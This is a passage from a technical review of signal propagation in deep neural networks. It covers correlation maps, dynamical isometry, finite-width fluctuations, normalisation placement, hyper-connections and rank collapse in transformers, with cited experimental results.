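cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

as Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, set out. Two inputs at right angles have correlation 0. After one layer their correlation is 0.32, after ten layers 0.87, and after fifty layers 0.99, which corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees. The activation vectors keep their length throughout.

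The convergence slows as the angle θ shrinks, because each layer reduces a small θ by only about θ²/(3π). After l layers, for large l, θ is about 3π/l and 1 − c is about 9π²/(2l²). Setting χ = 1 removes the exponential convergence because it makes the slope of the correlation map exactly 1 at c = 1. For c < 1, the ReLU map still lies slightly above the identity line, so each layer adds a little correlation.

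Smooth functions such as tanh offer more control over how quickly differences between inputs shrink. Caesar gives 1 − c ≈ 1/(κl) for large l, where κ is about 2q*² when q* is small. A network with small q* therefore preserves differences through more layers, but only because it is nearly linear, and a network needs some nonlinearity to represent anything interesting. ReLU doesn't offer this control because it has the same shape at every scale.

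A high correlation does not prove that information has been lost. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature never properly defines signal propagation, and that adding a constant vector to every example in a dataset can greatly change their correlations, even though subtracting it would recover the original data. The objection is fair for exact arithmetic and infinite width, where a later layer could in principle amplify any difference, but in a real network random fluctuations can swamp small differences.

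### Dynamical isometry

χ is the mean squared singular value of a layer's Jacobian. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions, so χ is an average over directions. For a large n × n Gaussian matrix whose entries have variance 1/n, the squared singular values average 1 but range from nearly 0 to about 4. When many such matrices are multiplied together, vectors along some directions explode while those along others vanish.

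Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all singular values of the input-output Jacobian are close to 1. It requires the weight matrices to be close to orthogonal, so that they nearly preserve the length of vectors, and the slopes of φ to be close to 1. A tanh network with small q* meets the slope requirement, but a ReLU network cannot, because half of its slopes are zero.

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and whose width is the number of channels. They trained two 4,000-layer tanh networks on MNIST with the same critical weight variance. The network with Gaussian weights was still below 60 per cent accuracy after 90,000 steps, whereas the one with orthogonal weights exceeded 60 per cent within one pass through the data and reached 95 per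 cent after 10,000 steps. Since χ was the same in both, the difference came from the spread of the singular values.

Convolution creates a further problem because a filter that averages over neighbouring positions gradually blurs the image, so even at criticality only spatially uniform signals survive to great depth. Xiao and colleagues therefore initialised every filter weight to zero except those at the filter's centre, which formed an orthogonal matrix. With this scheme they trained networks of up to 10,000 layers without residual connections or normalisation. The networks reached 99 per cent test accuracy on MNIST and 82 per cent on CIFAR-10, and needed the same number of passes through the data regardless of depth.

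Test accuracy, however, stopped improving with depth somewhere in the tens or hundreds of layers. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues concluded that residual connections and normalisation probably improve what a network can learn, as well as making it easier to train.

### Fluctuations at finite width

Mean-field theory predicts the same result for every random network, but real layers have finite width, so their gains vary. The variation at each layer is small, of order 1/√n for width n, but the random gains multiply over many layers.

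Caesar illustrates the effect with a signal that each layer multiplies by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The mean across networks stays at 1, but in a typical network the signal shrinks by 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. A few networks with many factors of 1.1 offset this shrinkage in the mean. A developer trains one network, so the typical value matters more than the mean.

In a ReLU network with He initialisation and n units per layer, each layer multiplies the squared length of a signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. The logarithm of the squared length therefore follows a random walk. After L layers, the logarithm has fallen by about 5L/(2n) on average, with a variance of about 5L/n. In a network with 50 layers of 1,000 units, the squared length typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 up or down. If each layer has 50 units instead, the median squared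 length falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value, and the squared length typically varies by a factor of about 9 above or below that median.

Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proved the corresponding result for gradients. In a ReLU network with weight variance 2/n, the mean of each squared entry of the input-output Jacobian does not depend on depth, but the fluctuations around that mean grow exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden layers' widths. This sum is about L/n for a network of depth L whose hidden layers all have width n. When it is large, derivatives within a single network differ by orders of magnitude, so no single learning rate suits them all. One very narrow layer can dominate the sum, so for a given total number of units, equally wide layers are best.

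Hanin and Nica showed in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the length of a vector passed through such layers is approximately log-normal when depth and width grow together. Hanin extended the analysis to a broad class of nonlinearities in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022). The ratio of depth to width, L/n, acts as an effective depth, and a simplified version of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs if and only if this ratio is large. A 100-layer network is therefore safe at width 10,000 but not at width 100.

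Finite width also makes inputs converge faster. Jakub and Nica found that the angle between two inputs to a ReLU network shrinks by an additional factor of about exp(−1/n) per layer, so the convergence becomes exponential at sufficient depth. They trained 45 architectures ten times each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Architectures with a smaller predicted final angle tended to have lower test accuracy. Each run lasted only one pass through the data, so some of the less accurate networks may have been slow to train rather than unable to learn.

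Caesar measured how much information survives these effects. He sent 128 pairs of inputs with different similarities through the same random tanh network and estimated how much the similarity of the outputs revealed about the similarity of the inputs. For small q* on the critical line, the result was about ½ log₂(1 + 1.2n/L) bits per pair. This is 3.5 bits when the width n is 100 times the depth L, but only 0.6 when the two are equal. ReLU networks transmitted fewer bits, by a factor of 1.3 to 4.6.

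He also calculated how finite width moves the critical line. A tanh network of width n with σ_b² = 0.05 needs a σ_w² about 8/n above the mean-field value to keep the typical distance between inputs constant. This correction strongly affects gradients in narrow networks. At width 64, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8 per cent of its value at the output on the mean-field line and 83 per cent on the corrected line.

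Its effect on accuracy was much smaller. Caesar trained a hundred networks of width 64 on MNIST for each of several initialisations, without normalisation or residual connections:

| Network and initialisation | Accuracy, 32 layers | Accuracy, 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1 | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| tanh, mean-field critical line | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| tanh, corrected critical line | 95.2% | 90.3% |
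| tanh, orthogonal weights, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4% | 94.3% |
| ReLU, He initialisation | 91.0% | 49.1% |
| Leaky ReLU with slope chosen for the depth | 94.0% | 92.5% |

The last figure excludes 21 networks that diverged. At a third of the learning rate, all hundred trained and reached 91.1 per cent. The mean-field and corrected lines differed by less than the statistical error at both depths. Most of the difference from the standard tanh rule came from the choice of q* and the scale of the first layer. He initialisation failed at 96 layers even though it preserves the mean squared signal exactly. A leaky ReLU, which gives negative inputs a small slope instead of setting them to zero, mostly avoided this failure because it compresses angles less.

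The extra depth barely hurt the orthogonal networks. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths exactly, so only the nonlinearity causes fluctuations. This probably explains how Xiao and colleagues could train 10,000 layers with only 128 channels, a depth-to-width ratio of 78. The L/n limit is therefore specific to independent random weights.

Large language models are far from this limit. The six K2-Horizon models have L/n between about 0.009 and 0.019. Each block contains several matrices, but residual connections weaken their effect. Fluctuations at initialisation are therefore unlikely to explain the loss spikes in those runs.

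### Signal propagation during training

The most serious objection to this theory is that it describes only the first step of training. The derivations assume that the weights are independent of the activations they multiply, and gradient descent breaks that independence immediately. Even an accurate theory of random networks might therefore be of little use for understanding a model trained for 100,000 steps.

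The theory predicts which transformers can start training. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, extended it to attention, where the quantity to preserve is the difference between tokens. They calculated which combinations of query and key weights and residual strength should allow training of a 60-layer BERT model, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. In their tests, models initialized with other combinations failed to train.

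Some predictions also still hold after long training. Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Get Stable*, derived formulas for the variance of activations and gradients in each part of a transformer. At initialisation, the formulas were accurate to within 10 per cent for models of up to 768 layers. After 150,000 training steps, the gradients of a 64-layer model with 30 billion parameters still grew towards the early layers roughly as predicted. The activations of a 48-layer model also still grew towards the output roughly as predicted after 100,000 steps. Kedia and colleagues take this as evidence that a model stays in the regime it started in. A simpler explanation may be that residual connections add up the outputs of many blocks, which could produce a similar pattern whether or not the weights still look random.

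A stronger reply is to measure signal propagation throughout training. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* while studying outlier features, units whose activations are much larger than their layer's average. Such units make it hard to store activations as 8-bit integers, because one huge value stretches the range that the 256 levels must cover.

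They measured outliers with a form of kurtosis. Let s² be a unit's mean squared activation over a set of inputs. The kurtosis is the mean of s⁴ over all units, divided by the square of the mean of s². It equals 1 if all units are equally active and n if only one of the n units is active.

This quantity has an exact link to the similarity of inputs. Put the activations of m inputs in a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. The squared entries of XXᵀ, which holds the dot products between inputs, have the same sum as those of XᵀX, which holds the dot products between units. Separating the diagonal of XᵀX gives

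m²n × kurtosis + (squared dot products between different units) = (squared dot products between all pairs of inputs)

The identity does not assume random weights, so it holds at every step of training. The right-hand side is mn² when the inputs' representations are orthogonal and equally long, and m times larger, m²n², when they are identical. As the representations become more alike, at least one term on the left must therefore grow, and the kurtosis is one of those terms.

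The kurtosis need not be the term that grows. If all inputs have the same vector and its entries are all +1 or −1, the kurtosis is still 1. He, Noci and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on measurements instead. In a pre-norm transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000. That layer also had the highest average correlation between inputs, above 0.8, and the two measures peaked at similar points in training. Scaling down the residual branches reduced both.

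They also built a transformer block without the standard normalisation layers. It scales down the residual branches, which preserves signals at initialisation, and normalises queries and keys to stop attention from concentrating on a few tokens. Without the second change, training was unstable even though the initial signals were well behaved. With both changes, the block matched the loss of the standard design at 7 billion parameters over 6 billion training tokens. Its peak kurtosis stayed below 10, while the standard model's exceeded 600.

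The optimiser also affected kurtosis. In pre-norm models with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP, which applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates, reduced the average final kurtosis from 61 to 5. The architecture was the same, so signal propagation at initialisation cannot explain the difference.

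## Residual connections and normalisation

In a plain network, any error in a layer's gain compounds with depth. A block with a residual connection computes x + f(x), where f is called the branch, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the Jacobian of f. With random weights, the branch's output is roughly uncorrelated with its input, so their variances add. Squared gradients add in the same way, so if the branch alone would multiply the mean squared gradient by χ, the whole block multiplies it by 1 + χ. This factor is never below 1, so a badly scaled branch can make gradients explode but cannot make them vanish on average. The residual connection also helps keep the representations of different tokens distinct.

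### Variance along the residual stream

Suppose the stream starts with variance 1 and each branch produces an output with the same variance as its input. The variance then doubles at every block and reaches 2^L after L blocks. Multiplying every branch's output by 1/√L reduces the variance each block adds to 1/L of its input's variance. The variance after L blocks is then (1 + 1/L)^L, which approaches e, about 2.72, as L grows.

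Pre-norm also limits the growth in variance, by normalising the input to each branch. Each branch's output then has a variance of about 1 however large the stream has become, so the stream's variance after L blocks is about 1 + L.

| Blocks L | Unscaled branches | Branches scaled by 1/√L | Pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.59 | 11 |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.69 | 51 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 2.70 | 101 |

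A transformer block adds to its stream twice, so the last row describes a transformer with 50 blocks.

Many developers combine pre-norm with scaled branches. *Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used initialisation that multiplies the last matrix of each branch by 1/√(2N), where N is the number of transformer blocks. A stronger factor of 1/L would also bound the variance, but the choice of factor affects how much the branches can learn.

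### Post-norm and pre-norm

Post-norm keeps the stream's variance at 1 by normalising after every addition. If the stream and the branch output each have variance 1, their sum has variance 2, so the normalisation divides the sum by √2. The skip path is therefore no longer an identity, and over 100 additions the direct contribution of the original input shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

During backpropagation, each addition multiplies the mean squared gradient by (1 + χ)/2, which preserves the gradient's size if χ = 1. If χ = 0.8, the mean squared gradient falls by 10 per cent at each addition, and after 100 additions the gradient is 0.5 per cent as large as it was at the output. Gradients in a deep post-norm network therefore tend to be largest near the output.

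Pre-norm has a milder imbalance in the opposite direction. Normalising a stream whose entries have standard deviation σ also divides small changes by σ, so the Jacobian across each residual addition is the identity plus J/σ, where J is the Jacobian of the branch for a normalised input. If σ² is close to l at the l-th addition and the branch preserves the size of gradients, the mean squared gradient grows by a factor of 1 + 1/l as it passes back through that addition. Over 100 additions the gradient becomes about ten times larger, with the largest values in the first blocks. Kedia and colleagues measured growth of this kind in trained models.

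The same arithmetic suggests why post-norm depends on warmup. Suppose one training step changes the output of every branch by 1 per cent, in random directions. In a post-norm network, each branch contributes half the variance of the sum, and later blocks pass the change on at full size. After 100 additions, the final vector has moved by about 7 per cent. In a pre-norm network, the change at the l-th addition is added to a stream whose variance is already about l, so the final vector moves by only about 2 per cent. As depth L increases, the post-norm change grows like √L, while the pre-norm change barely grows. A learning rate that suits a trained post-norm model can therefore be too high for the first steps, when the weights are random and Adam's averages are based on only a few batches.

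*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared post-norm and pre-norm under identical training settings. At 130 million parameters, they reached almost equal perplexity (the exponential of the loss), with 26.95 for post-norm and 26.73 for pre-norm. At 250 million, 350 million and 1 billion parameters, post-norm failed, with perplexities around 1,400, while pre-norm reached 21.9, 19.6 and 17.0. DeepNorm, a modified post-norm that gives the skip path more weight, failed at 350 million and 1 billion. All the methods shared one learning rate at each size, so post-norm might have trained at a lower one, but the comparison still shows that post-norm trains under a narrower range of settings than pre-norm.

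### A small stream in the first blocks

Pre-norm models also have loss spikes. Takase and colleagues attribute some of them to the first blocks, where the stream can be too small. They bound the gradient by a product with one factor for each attention or feed-forward part. For a feed-forward part the factor is

1 + s₁s₂(√n + √m)²/σ

Here n is the width, m is the number of units inside the feed-forward part, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the weights in its two matrices, and σ is the standard deviation of the stream entering it. A random n × m matrix whose weights have standard deviation s stretches a vector by at most about s(√n + √m), which gives the numerator, and the normalisation divides by σ. The factor for attention has the same form, with the weights of its output matrix in the numerator.

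These factors stay close to 1 if the weights in the branches are small, which Takase and colleagues call "small sub-layers", and the stream is large, which they call "large shortcut". The widely used initialisation meets only the first condition. It draws the token vectors, like the other weights, with variance 2/(5n), where n is the width, so at width 4,096 a token vector enters the first block with entries of size about 0.01.

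For a model with 32 blocks and m = 4n, the numerator is 0.45 at any width. The factor is then about 46 for a feed-forward part that receives a stream of size 0.01. Multiplying the token vectors by √n raises their entries to 0.63 and lowers the factor to 1.7. Without this scaling, 1/σ in the first blocks grows like √n, so wider models start with a looser bound. Vaswani and colleagues included the scaling in the original transformer, but later implementations dropped it.

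Takase and colleagues tested the two conditions on models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. The standard models had loss spikes, and the larger one had more of them. In one run at 1.7 billion parameters the loss exploded at about step 13,000. Reducing the gradient of the token vectors to a tenth, which other developers had recommended, did not prevent spikes. The models with multiplied or normalised token vectors had no spikes.

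At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise around step 10,000 and training had to stop. The model with multiplied token vectors finished with a perplexity of 14.47 on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both models trained and reached perplexities of 15.12 and 15.25. Multiplying the vectors therefore helped by making the higher learning rate usable.

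These experiments are better evidence than the derivation, because the bound assumes random weights, a single attention head and a linear feed-forward part. If the bound is loose, it allows for a large gradient but doesn't predict one. The worst failures also came at least 10,000 steps after initialisation, when the weights were no longer random. Takase and colleagues recommend combining their conditions with other stabilising methods, since they cannot show that the conditions fully remove the instability. They also found that making the stream too large hurts performance.

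### Late blocks that change little

A large σ makes each block more stable but less effective. If the l-th branch adds a vector of size 1 to a stream of size √l, the fourth addition changes the stream's direction by about 27 degrees and the hundredth by about 6. The block's Jacobian also approaches the identity as σ grows. Sun and colleagues call the resulting weakness of late layers the "curse of depth".

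Researchers removed one layer at a time from trained models, without further training, and measured the drop in performance. In pre-norm models from the Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek families, removing a deep layer barely changed the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and sometimes improved it. This was true of many layers after the 18th. BERT-Large, a post-norm model, showed the opposite pattern. Removing late layers seriously reduced its performance, while removing early ones had little effect.

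BERT differs from the other models in much more than normalisation, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in normalisation, and they found the same pattern. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first barely lowered its score on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. However, models this small score not far above guessing on that test, so the score had little room to fall.

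The number of wasted layers seems to grow in proportion to depth. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* found that the share of layers in effective use stays roughly constant as models grow. The share was no higher on harder tasks, or in models trained to reason at length before answering. Linear growth of the variance would also produce a constant share. If all branches add independent vectors of equal size, the stream halfway through the network has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the final stream, however deep the network is.

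Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the variance grows exponentially, but their lemma gives exponential growth only as an upper bound and linear growth as the lower bound. Exponential growth would also fit poorly with idle layers, because each branch's output would have to grow with the stream, and late blocks would then still change the stream substantially. If the branch outputs have fixed size, the stream grows fastest when they all point in the same direction, in which case its size grows like the depth L and its variance like L².

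Training increases the variance beyond its initial value. In the 130-million-parameter model, the variance in the deep layers rose after about 2,000 steps and reached 175 in the last layer. To limit this growth, Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. With this scaling, the variance stayed below about 25, and removing deep layers harmed performance more than it did without the scaling, which suggests that the model used those layers more.

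LayerNorm Scaling lowered perplexity from 21.92 to 20.35 at 250 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, a short run for that size, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. Part of the gain comes from the choice of baseline, which lacked the usual scaled initialisation. At 250 million parameters, adding that initialisation alone lowered perplexity to 20.98, more than half of the improvement. Combining the two methods gave 20.79, worse than LayerNorm Scaling alone.

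It is also unclear why the method works. At initialisation, the factor 1/√l makes the late branches smaller, which should weaken them further, so the benefit must come from how the branches develop during training. In an image classifier, applying the same scaling after the normalisation reduced accuracy from 67.9 to 66.4 per cent, whereas scaling the branch outputs raised it to 68.8 per cent.

### Hyper-connections

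Hyper-connections, an architecture from 2024, test how much depends on the skip path being an identity. They replace the residual stream with several parallel streams, usually four. A read gate combines the streams into the input of each branch, and a write gate distributes the branch's output among them. Between blocks, a learned 4 × 4 matrix H mixes the streams. The original signal therefore reaches the end of the network multiplied by

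H_L H_{L−1} ⋯ H₂ H₁

which is again a product of matrices, as in a network without skip connections. Sixty matrices that each amplify a signal by 14 per cent would together amplify it about 2,600-fold.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed this in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. They measured the product's worst-case gain as the largest sum of absolute values in any row for the forward signal, and in any column for gradients. The gain peaked at about 3,000, compared with 1 for an ordinary residual connection. The loss surged at around step 12,000, when the gradient norm was also unstable.

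Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC, keep the mixing between streams because it accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 by which hyper-connections lowered the loss in the mHC tests. They require each mixing matrix H to be doubly stochastic, meaning that its entries are non-negative and every row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the sum over all streams stays the same.

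Products of such matrices remain bounded at any depth. If the rows of A and B sum to 1, so do the rows of AB, and the same is true of columns. A product of doubly stochastic matrices is therefore doubly stochastic, with a gain of exactly 1. It also cannot lengthen a vector, because every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Permutation matrices preserve a vector's length because they only reorder its entries, and an average of vectors of equal length is never longer than they are.

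To obtain such a matrix, the model exponentiates 16 unconstrained numbers, which makes them positive, and then alternately rescales the columns and rows to sum to 1. This procedure, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, becomes exact only after infinitely many rounds. Xie and colleagues used 20, and the gain of the full product reached about 1.6. The loss surge disappeared, and the final loss was 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual model. Benchmark scores also rose:

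| Benchmark | Ordinary residual | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Even the unstable model beat the ordinary one on every benchmark, so most of the gain came from the extra streams and their connections. The constraint added a smaller improvement on seven of the eight benchmarks. With four streams and heavily optimised code, mHC increased training time by 6.7 per cent, mainly because the processor must move a wider stream in and out of memory.

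### Criticisms of constrained mixing

Doubly stochastic matrices cannot amplify signals, but they can average away the differences between streams. With two streams, a matrix that moves 5 per cent of each stream into the other preserves their sum and shrinks their difference by 10 per cent. After 60 blocks, 0.2 per cent of the difference remains. A model can avoid this loss by mixing the streams very little.

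Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found that the mixing matrices in trained models stay close to the identity. In a 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters, the median largest entry in a row of these matrices stayed between 0.90 and 1. The matrices in two later variants also stayed close to the identity. One variant, mHC-lite, builds exactly doubly stochastic matrices from all possible permutations, so it uses 24 permutations for four streams and 40,320 for eight. The other, KromHC, avoids this growth by combining smaller matrices, but cannot represent every doubly stochastic matrix.

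Liu and colleagues propose allowing negative entries while still requiring that the rows and columns sum to 1 and that the matrix never lengthens a vector. Such a matrix can rotate the differences between streams without shrinking them, and products of these matrices are still bounded. Liu and colleagues report higher benchmark scores than with doubly stochastic matrices.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, tested whether mixing is needed at all, using mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters:

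| Read and write gates | Mixing | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary residual) | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | Identity | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |

Constrained mixing contributed almost nothing. With fixed gates it was no better than an ordinary residual connection, and with learned gates it was no better than leaving the streams unmixed. Unconstrained mixing helped, which agrees with Xie and colleagues' measurements, but it brings back the unbounded product. With learned gates and no mixing, every stream has an exact identity path again. At 30 billion parameters, this version and mHC both reached a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for the ordinary model. Tencent uses the version without mixing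 in its Hy4 preview model.

The overhead of mHC also depends on the size of the model. Zhang and colleagues measured about 7 per cent at width 6,144, close to DeepSeek's figure, but 27 per cent at width 1,024. Their design, SimpleHC, drops the mixing and computes the gates for four successive parts at once, so the model reads and writes the wide stream less often. SimpleHC had an overhead of 2.4 per cent at width 6,144 and matched the loss of mHC at 30 billion parameters.

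In a stress test, Zhang and colleagues trained 64-layer models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the usual learning rate. Gradient norms reached about 1.9 million with mHC but stayed bounded in both versions without mixing. In one early layer that they examined, the trouble started in a mixture-of-experts component rather than in the mixing. The component turned an input of typical size 0.3 into an output of about 23,000. In another case, the mixing matrix still had row sums of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 after 20 rounds of rescaling, and the mixing enlarged an existing outlier by 38 per cent. The mixing matrix depends on its input, which gives gradients an additional path. In one spike, the gradient along this path was about nine times the gradient through the matrix. It is unresolved whether that came from the mathematics or from rounding.

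DeepSeek used mHC with four streams and 20 rounds of rescaling in both DeepSeek-V4 models, but still needed clamping and anticipatory routing to control outliers in the experts. A bounded skip path limits how much the network amplifies an outlier between blocks, but a branch can still produce one.

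## Rank collapse and other losses of difference between representations

"Feature collapse" is a loose name for several processes in which a network's vectors lose their differences. They differ in which vectors become alike:

| Name | What becomes alike | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase | Different inputs to the same random network | Correlation between their pre-activations, which tends to 1 |
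| Rank collapse | The tokens of one sequence, as depth grows | Mean cosine similarity between tokens, which tends to 1 |
| Representational collapse | The last tokens of a sequence, as the sequence gets longer | Distance between the last two token vectors |
| Dimensional collapse | The vectors of a whole dataset, which fill only a few of the available directions | Effective rank |
| Neural collapse | Examples of the same class | Variance within classes divided by variance between classes |

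*Transformers need glasses!* (2024) used representational collapse to explain why language models fail at simple copying and counting. Suppose a long sequence ends with the same token repeated. If attention is spread evenly, the last vector averages over all T tokens and the one before it over T − 1, so the two differ by only about 1/T. With a thousand tokens, bf16 rounding can erase that difference. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues proved that rank collapse implies representational collapse, but not the reverse.

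In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled images by giving two altered copies of an image similar vectors. The network could meet this goal by giving every image the same vector. Training methods prevent this, but the vectors may still occupy only a small part of the space, a problem called dimensional collapse.

Neural collapse happens at the end of classifier training. The representations of each class's examples converge on their class mean, and the class means approach a simplex, in which they are all equally far apart (summarised in Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*). This need not be a failure, because a classifier only has to tell classes apart, but it could harm a later task that needs the differences within a class.

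### Stable rank, effective rank and cosine similarity

The exact rank of a matrix is a poor measure of collapse, because even a minute difference between tokens counts as a full extra direction. Softer measures use the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the matrix with one row per token, usually after subtracting the mean token from every row:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

participation ratio = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

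effective rank = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …), where pᵢ is the share of σᵢ² in the total

These measures of rank can differ widely. If a matrix has one squared singular value of 100 and 99 others of 1 each, its exact rank is 100, its effective rank is about 20, its participation ratio is 3.9 and its stable rank is 2.0.

Cosine similarity is easier to interpret. *KiteNorm* (2026), a paper on post-norm transformers, uses its average over token pairs and reports that other measures of rank collapse behave similarly in practice. The measures can still give different results. Suppose every token is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and its own vector of length 1, with all of these vectors at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between any two tokens is then 0.9, but with many tokens, subtracting their mean would remove the shared vector and leave each token's own vector almost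 unchanged.

### Repeated averaging in attention

Attention outputs are weighted averages of the values, so they usually differ less from one another than the values do. If two tokens have the values 0 and 1, and each puts weight 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on the other, one layer turns the values into 0.4 and 0.6, shrinking their difference to a fifth. After ten layers with the same weights, the difference is about 10⁻⁷. The value matrix does not prevent this, because it applies the same linear map to every token.

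In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that tokens in a pure attention network, without skip connections or feed-forward parts, converge even faster. The reason is that the weights depend on the tokens. Write each token as xᵢ = x̄ + rᵢ, where x̄ is a vector common to all tokens, and let M combine the query and key matrices. The score between tokens i and j is then

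xᵢMxⱼ = x̄Mx̄ + rᵢMx̄ + x̄Mrⱼ + rᵢMrⱼ

The softmax cancels x̄Mx̄ and rᵢMx̄, because they do not depend on j. The term x̄Mrⱼ is the same for every i, so only rᵢMrⱼ makes one token's attention weights differ from another's. If the tokens differ by about r, this term has size r². The weights average values that also differ by about r, so the outputs differ by about r³.

If the constant of proportionality is 1, a difference of 0.5 becomes 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two, 7 × 10⁻⁹ after three and 4 × 10⁻²⁵ after four. This convergence is called doubly exponential because the exponent triples with every layer. The proof applies only when the weights and initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues observed the convergence much more widely.

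The earlier theorem covers attention in which every token can attend to every other. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that token representations under pure attention still converge, at least exponentially, when a mask restricts which tokens can attend to which. This holds if all tokens can attend, directly or through others, to some common token, which in a language model is the first token. Masks that allow only local attention slow the convergence, because information needs several layers to cross the sequence.

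### How skip connections slow rank collapse

The output of a pure attention network with L layers and H heads per layer is a sum over H^L paths, each passing through one head in every layer. The output of every path approaches a rank-one matrix as L grows. Skip connections add shorter paths, including one that bypasses every attention layer and leaves the tokens unchanged.

When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from trained BERT, ALBERT and XLNet models, the token representations quickly converged. The feed-forward layers had not been trained on such inputs, so a model trained without skip connections might collapse more slowly. They also isolated individual paths in small transformers trained to memorise labels, sort letters and find convex hulls. Paths through a single attention layer reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while long paths were little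 more accurate than guessing.

Skip connections do not remove the averaging. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, analysed random transformers with uniform attention, in which every token receives the same vector from the attention branch. If the branches are not scaled down, each attention sublayer doubles the mean square of the tokens' shared component relative to that of their individual components. For 128 tokens that start orthogonal to one another, their formulas give a mean cosine between tokens of about 0.5 after 7 blocks and 0.97 after 12. Scaling every branch by 1/√L, where L is the number of blocks, keeps the mean cosine near 0.01 even in a very deep network.

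These formulas omit normalisation. Pre-norm slows the alignment because each branch adds less relative to the growing residual stream. Giorlandino and Goldt calculate that tokens merge much later with pre-norm than with post-norm.

### Vanishing query and key gradients

Rank collapse prevents a network from learning where to attend. If all value vectors equal the same vector v, then every weighted average of them is also v. Changing the attention weights therefore doesn't change the output, so the gradient of the loss is zero with respect to the query and key matrices that determine those weights.

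Noci and colleagues proved this for random weights under uniform attention. The expected squared gradient for the queries depends on the tokens' covariance, which is zero when all tokens are equal. The gradient for the value matrix depends on the mean token, so it doesn't vanish. In their simulations of post-norm networks, query and key gradients shrank with depth while value gradients grew. Adam can partly correct this imbalance, but it can't recover information from a gradient that is exactly zero.

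Noci and colleagues trained post-norm translation models and found that escaping rank collapse becomes harder with depth, although one might expect the first layers, whose tokens still differ, to learn first and restore differences in later layers.

### Uniform and saturated attention at initialisation

The assumption of uniform attention holds only if the initial query and key weights are small. With large weights, a few random scores dominate the softmax and attention concentrates on a few tokens, which is called entropy collapse. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated where the transition between the two regimes occurs for long sequences.

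For normalised tokens, the standard deviation of the scores can be written as s = β√(ln T), where T is the number of tokens and β measures the scale of the query and key weights. If the scores are normally distributed, the average of exp(score) comes mostly from scores near s², and the largest of T scores is about s√(2 ln T). When s² is below this maximum, many tokens contribute to the softmax's denominator and each gets a tiny weight. When s² is above it, no token has a score near s², and the few largest scores take most of the weight. The change happens at s = √(2 ln T), or β = √2, which for 1,024 tokens is a standard deviation of 3.7.

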